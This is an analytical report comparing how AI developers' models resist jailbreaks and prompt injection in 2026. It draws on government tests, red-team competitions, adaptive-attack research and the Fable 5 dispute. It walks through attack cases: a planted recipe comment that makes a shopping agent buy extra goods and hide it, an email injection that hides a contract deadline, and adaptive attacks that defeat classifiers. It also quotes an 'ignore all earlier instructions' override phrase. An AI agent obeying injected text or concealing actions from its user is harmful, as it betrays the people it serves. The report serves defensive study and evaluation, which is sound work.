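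Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is part of the weights, and users can remove its effect with further training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company limited the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners. That restriction also depends on Z.ai controlling access. The delay's lasting benefit is that it gave defenders time to repair flaws before the weights came out. Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects.

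### US government tests of Chinese models

In July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't show whether American models had better safeguards, because the testers switched off those models' outer protections to measure their full ability.

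CAISI's assessment of an earlier Z.ai model is more informative about jailbreaks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, the results depended on the kind of request:

- Asked directly for help with malicious hacking, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it.
- Set to work as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks, it never refused.
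- On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so one that seemed to work could still be of little use to an attacker. The model also resisted prompt injection better than the other open-weight models in the assessment, though not as well as the closed American models.

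CAISI tested the American models with their public classifiers on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without classifiers, as a private user might. The gap may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models' training, as with Artificial Analysis's index. Z.ai's own service might also have blocked more requests. CAISI did not try to remove any model's refusals, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

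The September 2025 comparison covered three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528). With public jailbreaks, they gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests, according to TechRepublic, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to attacks that hijack an AI agent.

CAISI is not neutral, since its duties include helping advance American leadership in AI. But it reported both good and bad results for GLM-5.2, and FAR.AI found similar weaknesses in a later DeepSeek model.

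### Less care, less money or no outer layer?

The missing classifiers probably explain much of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed products, since Claude was also easy to jailbreak without them. But classifiers can't explain differences among open-weight models that all ran without them. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on biology under the same conditions. If the American range in the 2025 comparison includes gpt-oss, it did far better than DeepSeek's models, also without classifiers. Both results fit the Future of Life Institute's index, in which OpenAI and Z.ai score higher than DeepSeek, but two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

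Money may explain some of the rest. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so it had much less to spend on safeguards than OpenAI did. But its stock-market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, which should have made it easier to raise funds.

The best evidence of insufficient care is that the old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because testing a new model against a known attack costs very little. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but it delayed releasing the next model's weights for safety reasons. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much lack of care, lack of money and missing classifiers each contribute to these models' vulnerability, but lack of care seems a more likely explanation for DeepSeek than for Z.ai.

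A developer's focus on safety doesn't yet make much difference to how well its open-weight models resist tampering. No developer of these models, whatever its safety rating, has convincingly shown that their refusals can survive attempts to remove them. A careful developer can still reduce the risk by testing the worst case and by not releasing a model that would be too dangerous without refusals.

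### The case for open release

Organisations choose open-weight models to save money, keep private data on their own machines, and adapt the model to their needs. A country or hospital that could never build a leading model can run one under its own rules. Even some critics of Chinese models accept these benefits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) helped produce a November report on the risks of relying on Chinese models, and the report's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative.

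Open weights also let outsiders study safeguards in ways that closed services don't allow. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's study of how models compute refusals and Biroli's study of repeated attacks both relied on open-weight models, and FAR.AI used them when drafting its test requests. A downloaded model stays the same, so other researchers can repeat a test without wondering whether the company has changed a classifier. But any weakness they find will stay in every existing copy.

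Defenders of open release can also point out that the most dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in closed models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the strongest American models, with their outer safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Closed models may not keep this lead.

 eWeek reports that GLM-5.3, released only weeks later, scored 54.4% on the same set of exploit-building tasks, against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3 had scored 32%. The test conditions may have differed, but if open-weight models keep closing the gap, developers will have less time to prepare for the release of abilities they can't take back.

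## Does the same pattern hold for prompt injection?

The pattern holds only in part. Anthropic's models resist both jailbreaks and prompt injections well, and DeepSeek's do badly at both. But Google's models, which are easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's in most tests, had the best scores in a November 2026 test of prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied for first place in FAR.AI's jailbreak test, did no better in the prompt injection test than xAI's Grok 4.7.

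These results are also harder to credit to developers, because much of the protection against prompt injection comes from how a business designs the product around the model.

### A poisoned recipe page

Suppose a man asks a shopping agent to find a lentil soup recipe and put the ingredients in his supermarket basket. Somebody has posted a comment under the recipe telling AI assistants to add twelve jars of a certain brand of pickled beetroot.

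1. The agent starts with the shopping company's standing instructions and the man's request.
2. It uses a tool, here a program that fetches web pages. The tool returns the whole page, including the comment.
3. The model has to work out which parts of the text it now has are orders.
4. The comment seems relevant to the task, so the agent adds the beetroot along with the lentils.
5. The agent reports that the ingredients are in the basket and doesn't mention the beetroot.

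Refusal training doesn't help here, since buying beetroot is harmless and the order is wrong only because of who gave it.

CAISI also calls this kind of attack agent hijacking, and it can cause serious harm. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user misses the deadline without knowing why.

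Unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, an attacker who plants a comment on a web page usually can't see what the user asked for or reply to a refusal. But the attacker can practise on a private copy of the agent, and one comment then reaches every agent that opens the page. If it works on 0.5% of visits, 10,000 visits produce about 50 victims.

### Four defences

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless one of them grants it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material.

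The hierarchy is hard to apply perfectly because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A recipe, for example, is a list of instructions. The shopping agent has to accept "300 grams of lentils" and reject the beetroot, though both are text on the same page. Attackers can also make their text look like a message from the developer.

Another defence is to screen what tools return, such as web pages and emails, with a classifier before the model reads it. This can catch crude attacks, such as a command to ignore all earlier instructions. The beetroot comment is harder to catch because it resembles ordinary cooking advice. A classifier strict enough to block it would probably block many harmless pages too.

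Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the model follows the injected instructions. The shopping company could let its agent fill a basket but not pay, or could cap the quantity of any item. In a stricter design, the agent plans its steps before it reads any outside text, so a web page can supply details but can't add a step. OpenAI has built a related check into several ChatGPT products. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the check either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer.

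These limits make an agent less useful, and they can't stop it from misusing a permission it needs. For example, an email assistant that can mark messages as read can still mark the wrong one.

The product can also ask the user to confirm important actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A confirmation policy reduced the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the share fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests covered agents' mistakes in general, so they don't show how many prompt injections the policy would stop.

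Confirmation also relies on the user paying attention. The man would probably notice twelve jars of beetroot in his basket, but he might miss a single jar. Someone who approves dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

A developer can train the hierarchy into its model, but the business that builds the agent usually decides what the agent may do and when it must ask for confirmation. Either of them can add screening. A careful developer's model can therefore end up in a product with weak protections against prompt injection.

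The type of product also changes how often attacks on the same model succeed. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an automated attacker never succeeded within 200 attempts when the model was doing constrained coding tasks. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%.

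### Why fixed tests mislead

Defences against prompt injection often do well in their designers' tests but fail against serious attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

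The original tests had mainly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose attack software that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their software generated attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attacks to write the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

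Every type of defence failed:

- Two methods that add reminders or markers to the model's instructions allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks to succeed, but over 95% of the adaptive ones.
- A Meta model with special training against prompt injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four classifiers tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.
- Methods that rely on a hidden check, which the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, also failed. One of them failed most of the time even when the attacker had no knowledge of how it worked.

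Human attackers were still more successful than automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

Some defences may still be useful despite these results. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much effort it would take to break. They also gave their software the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. They consider classifiers worth using against unsophisticated attackers. But their findings are a strong reason to give little weight to any developer's near-zero score on a fixed test.

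### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, training produced real resistance only when the attacks kept improving as the model trained.

OpenAI has since used this approach on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't earn it by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI says it used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

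GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios replicated from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions was more successful, with at least one of 15 attempts working 27.0% of the time. The difference is partly due to the number of attempts and partly to how the attacks reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that the model did well when attacks came directly through chat but worse when they came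 through tools and outside content, which is how most real injections would arrive.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with more of the same method, and the Gray Swan figure fell to 8.5%. This is better evidence of progress, because Gray Swan collected the attacks independently of GPT-Red. But the set of attacks is fixed, and people attacking Astra directly might succeed more often.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratories. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training has made such attacks much harder. The agent also had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying emails, so training may not be the only reason the attempts failed. The result may not hold for other products either, since Anthropic's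 automated attacker broke the same model much more often when the model was operating a computer.

### What the competition found

The broadest public comparison of models using human attackers is by Dziemian and colleagues, published in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The models worked as coding agents, used tools such as email and shopping services, or operated a computer through its screen. Attackers knew which harmful action to cause and could see the conversation so far, which gave them an advantage over most real attackers.

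An attack usually had to meet two conditions: the agent performed the harmful action, and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. The success rates are per attempt:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had much lower attack success rates than most of the other models. These rates count an attack as successful only if the harmful action was concealed, and they would be higher without that requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, counting those where it wasn't concealed.

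Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to fail in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, in 13. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 were unusually powerful, working between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, an easy target, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the hardest model may therefore get a method that works on most of its competitors.

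OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, is not listed among them. But the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and Amazon's and Meta's models did poorly even though their developers had helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had its reasoning switched on, while most of the other models did not, and this should have helped it if anything.

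Google's models improved quickly. When the researchers retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In the same test, xAI's Grok 4 did about as well as OpenAI's models, although xAI has one of the lowest safety ratings.

### What developers disclose

System cards differ much more in how much they disclose, and Anthropic's disclose the most. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published attack success rates for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't break down its results that way or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" in its card for Gemini 3 but gave no success rate.

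The published figures also measure different things. VentureBeat later reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, at a rate of 31% before its safeguards engaged. This is the rate per attempt by an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. OpenAI's 99.79% resistance rate for GPT-6 Astra is also an average per attempt, but its attacks and environments were different. Comparing the two would make OpenAI's model look about 150 times as resistant, but nobody has shown that it is.

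Repeated attempts make a large difference here too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks assembled by Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. The last figure is far below what independent attempts would give, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

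Gray Swan has a newer benchmark, the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0, and was still adding models to it on 2 December 2026.

### A different leader in November 2026

A recent test by a security company puts Google first. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data, installs ransomware or tampers with a system. The table shows results for the eight companies that also appear in the Future of Life Institute's index:

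| Company | Newer model | Attacks succeeded | Older model | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 15.2% | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% | Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
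| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | V4-Flash-0731 | 49.5% |

PromptArmor labels these scores "k=5", meaning five attempts, but doesn't specify on the leaderboard whether a score is the average of the five or the chance that at least one works. The margins of error range from about two to seven percentage points. They could explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's lead over Anthropic.

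PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favour Google. In a second vendor's harsher test, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), all eight models tested as office agents failed in most of the 147 scenarios. The percentages clearly depend on who writes the scenarios, so the order of the models is more informative.

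### Comparing the two rankings

Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newest ones are near the top in both jailbreak and prompt injection tests. But strength against jailbreaks doesn't guarantee strength against injections. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet PromptArmor's injection attacks succeeded against it as often as against Grok 4.7, and slightly more often than against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

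Google's ranking differs most between jailbreaks and prompt injection. In November 2026, Gray Swan's jailbreaks for chemical weapons worked about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, while another Gemini 4 model did best on PromptArmor's prompt injection test. The two results come from different Gemini models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that the two problems need separate work and that Google had made more progress on prompt injection.

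Safety ratings still predict the broad order. Across the eight companies, the rank correlation between the index's five practice domains and PromptArmor's results is 0.88 for the newer models and 0.79 for the older ones. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the correlation is 0.9 for the newer models but only 0.2 for the older ones, mainly because xAI moved from last place to third among the remaining five. A single release can change the result that much, so the ratings are a poor guide to any one company outside the top three. They also did not predict which of the top three would come first.

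### Safety or sales?

Companies have a commercial reason to prevent prompt injection because it harms their customers, whereas a jailbreak usually threatens someone who isn't paying for the product. A business won't let an agent read its email or spend its money if a stranger can take control of the agent through a web page.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly says that as the company's browser agent becomes more useful, it also becomes "a higher-value target". VentureBeat presented Anthropic's published rates as figures companies could use when choosing what to buy. The market for finding flaws is also growing. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents.

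PromptArmor's results fit a commercial explanation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all did much better with their newer models, although their safety grades range from C to F. If concern about catastrophe were the main cause, the companies with the worst grades should have improved least. But xAI had the largest improvement, though it also had the most room to improve. A pressure they all share, such as demand from business customers, would explain this more easily. Shared techniques could also explain it, since companies can copy published defences whatever their motives.

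But demand doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's models already led the 2025 competition for agents, and VentureBeat credits the company with making prompt injection measurable while security teams still treated it as theoretical. A developer known for safety may have helped create the demand that its competitors then had to meet. A company worried about catastrophe also has its own reason to prevent these attacks, because a hijacked agent with access to critical systems could do serious damage.

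Commercially worthwhile work can also help against jailbreaks. OpenAI developed GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and later used it alongside other attackers to write jailbreaks that tested GPT-6 Astra on biology, violence and hacking.

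## Why can a safety-focused developer's model still be jailbroken?

In spring 2026, investigators working for the US Congress got usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT and Claude come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models resist jailbreaks better than most. An attacker needs to find only one gap, and even a careful developer can leave some because it has to choose which subjects to protect and how many legitimate requests to block.

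### The GAO's covert tests

The investigators were from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), they talked to experts and then chose two scenarios: building an explosive device to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO picked the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned each to a scenario.

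All four platforms provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026. Two helped with the explosive device and two with physical attacks on the grid. Their answers covered specific targets, places, times and methods, and each plan took less than 12 hours to produce.

In every case, the platform responded to GAO's prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators then got round these measures with common techniques. They used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans would work, which is a more demanding check than the judge models in most jailbreak tests. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the platforms assembled it in hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months.

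GAO labeled the products Platform A to Platform D, so readers can't match a result to a company. The tests show that all four products failed, but not which company's product is hardest to jailbreak. The results would be a poor basis for a ranking even if GAO had named the companies, because it ran one scenario on each platform and warns that the time needed for a jailbreak depends on the topic and the user's experience.

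### Why FAR.AI got a different result

A few weeks later, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because the testers defined success differently.

FAR.AI counted an attack as universal only if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. GAO needed one workable plan from each platform. An attack that works on 20% of requests would fall far short of FAR.AI's threshold, but someone who used it on ten requests would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the results were independent.

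FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks, while GAO's investigators could spend hours on one goal and change their approach when a platform refused a request.

GAO and FAR.AI probably also tested different models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later, and OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. GAO ran its tests in the spring, so it almost certainly used older models. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

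The choice of subject may also have mattered. FAR.AI's five domains included explosives but not physical attacks on the grid. If GAO paired platforms and scenarios at random, there was only a 1 in 6 chance that both Claude and ChatGPT were given the grid scenario, so at least one of them probably failed on a subject that FAR.AI also tested.

### Where the gaps come from

The best-supported explanation is that developers protect some subjects much more than others. AISI's experts needed far longer to jailbreak one model for biological misuse than for other harms. Some of the gaps are deliberate. Anthropic's hacking classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers cover some of the subjects they leave out. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop users from tricking Claude into revealing its standing instructions,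 because it publishes them. Someone who extracts them may call it a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that a safeguard failed.

Much of what earns a developer a high safety rating, such as a whistleblower policy or a study of how models form goals, does not directly make its models harder to jailbreak. Anthropic seems to have understood this before it launched Fable 5. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's hacking safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

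Testing can also miss jailbreaks, because testers can try only a small share of the possible prompts, and a product with hundreds of millions of users will receive many that they never thought of. The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Within three days of launch, researchers at Amazon reported a narrow way past the safeguards.

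Attackers can also hide what they want. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A drug company and a poisoner could ask for help with similar work in identical words. An attacker can split a project into questions that look innocent individually, and a classifier that checks each conversation separately may miss the larger project.

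This persistence raised success rates in Conley and Chang's tests of 15 models. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time with single prompts and between 8% and 88% in conversations, Geller reports in *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*. Conley and Chang got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to The Next Web. They tested the models without the companies' outer classifiers, so the finished products might not fail as quickly.

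The explanation with the least evidence is that competition has weakened safeguards. Several companies have softened their pause pledges, but those pledges are about when to release a model, and FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of Anthropic's models after Anthropic weakened its pledge. Competition may have led companies to release models before their safeguards were ready, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

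### How much to block

A developer can make most jailbreaks harder by blocking more requests, so a model's resistance depends partly on how many legitimate users its developer is willing to turn away. Because harmful requests are rare, stricter blocking can turn away many legitimate users for each harmful request it stops.

Suppose Alder's chatbot receives a million biology questions a week, and 100 of them are attempts to cause harm. At one setting, its classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 harmless questions. At a stricter setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, about 50,000. The stricter setting would block 49,000 more harmless questions to stop nine more harmful ones. That might be worthwhile if one of the nine could lead to an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome were a stolen password.

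Anthropic faced a choice like this with Fable 5. Its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifier could not yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones precisely enough. Anthropic released the model rather than hold it back for weeks or months, so that people in other fields could use it. It blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model.

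In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, but the classifier still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before and after the change.

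Those rates would show whether the company had only loosened the classifier's threshold, which lets more attacks through, or had made the classifier more accurate, which doesn't necessarily let more through. Anthropic's description suggests the company mainly improved accuracy.

Customers push developers to block less. In September, Anthropic said some users could see about 60% fewer interruptions to their cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. A developer that blocks too much may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

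Developers can ease the problem by verifying users. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. This helps the people whom strict classifiers hinder most, but a stolen or misused account then becomes another way around the safeguards.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak with the most serious consequence so far gave its users almost nothing new. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

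On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described jailbreaking the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to PBS.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened next. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m. Its ban on foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check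 its users' nationality.

#### What standard should a model meet?

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so it isn't clear how resistant to jailbreaks the government wanted the model to be. Anthropic treated the order as a demand that no developer could meet, arguing that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company at present and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

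Officials saw Anthropic's response to the report as the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. This is a more reasonable demand than perfect resistance, because a developer can fix a weakness it knows about even if it can't prevent every jailbreak.

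Most security specialists doubted there was much to fix. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, considered it routine defensive work, and Alex Stamos said the findings didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to the government that weekend, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

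In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

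The technique did get past a block, but only for requests that Anthropic chooses to block as a safety margin even though they are probably harmless. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the term covers any breach of the developer's rules or only breaches that lead to harm.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

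By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. So the company could fix the problem within weeks, as its critics had argued. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as Anthropic's defenders had warned. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

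Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on its future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke those commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on its scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

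The order is poor evidence that Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat because they were less capable than Mythos, so a similar weakness elsewhere might have gone unnoticed. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had also given its critics an argument by advertising how dangerous its technology could be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the security concerns a purported justification and saw the order as part of a campaign against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes.

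Safety-focused developers may get more news coverage of jailbreaks because they invite attacks on their models, pay for reports of successful ones and describe their models' dangers in public. A count of reported jailbreaks would therefore make a company that looks for them seem worse than one that doesn't.

### When a weakly governed developer has a resistant model

Developers with poor safety ratings can also build models that resist jailbreaks, at least on some tests. Alibaba Cloud got a D- on the Future of Life Institute's safety index but tied with OpenAI for the best HarmBench score. xAI got a failing grade on the index, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5. Several pressures could lead a company to improve its safeguards even if it doesn't care much about safety in general.

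Some evidence, including PromptArmor's results, supports commercial demand as an explanation for resistance to prompt injection. There is less evidence that it explains resistance to jailbreaks, which usually harm people other than the customer.

Government pressure can work. Within three weeks of the order against it, Anthropic had a classifier aimed at the exact weakness in Amazon's report. Anthropic is highly rated, so this doesn't show that a careless company would respond as well. But the pressure now reaches more developers, because the US government has extended its programme for testing unreleased models to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". A company that wants to launch on time has a reason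 to satisfy the government's testers, whatever it thinks of the risks.

Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect, and the $375 million verdict against Meta shows that juries will punish a company for failing to protect children. But no published test links such cases to jailbreak resistance. Lawsuits may lead a company to protect children or celebrities while leaving its safeguards against weapons unchanged.

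A developer can also buy protection from a specialist. Gray Swan, for example, lists a version of Nvidia's Nemotron under its own Cygnet label. This shows that outside safeguards are available, but not that a poorly rated company has used them to make its model highly resistant to jailbreaks.

The last possibility is that a company trains its model on a competitor's answers, and the model learns the competitor's refusals too. This is plausible because refusal is a learned behaviour, but the jailbreak tests provide no direct evidence of it. Copied refusals might be shallow, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but many kinds of training can produce shallow refusals, so we can't use shallowness to tell where a model's refusals came from.

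### Is jailbreak resistance a good sign of a safe developer?

The strongest argument against using jailbreak tests to judge a developer's safety is that they cover only harm that starts with an outsider sending text to an AI system. A company could block every such attack and still let thieves steal its model's weights, ignore warnings from its staff or build an agent that pursues its task recklessly. Safety frameworks and governance are supposed to address these dangers, among others, but neglecting them all would not change a jailbreak score.

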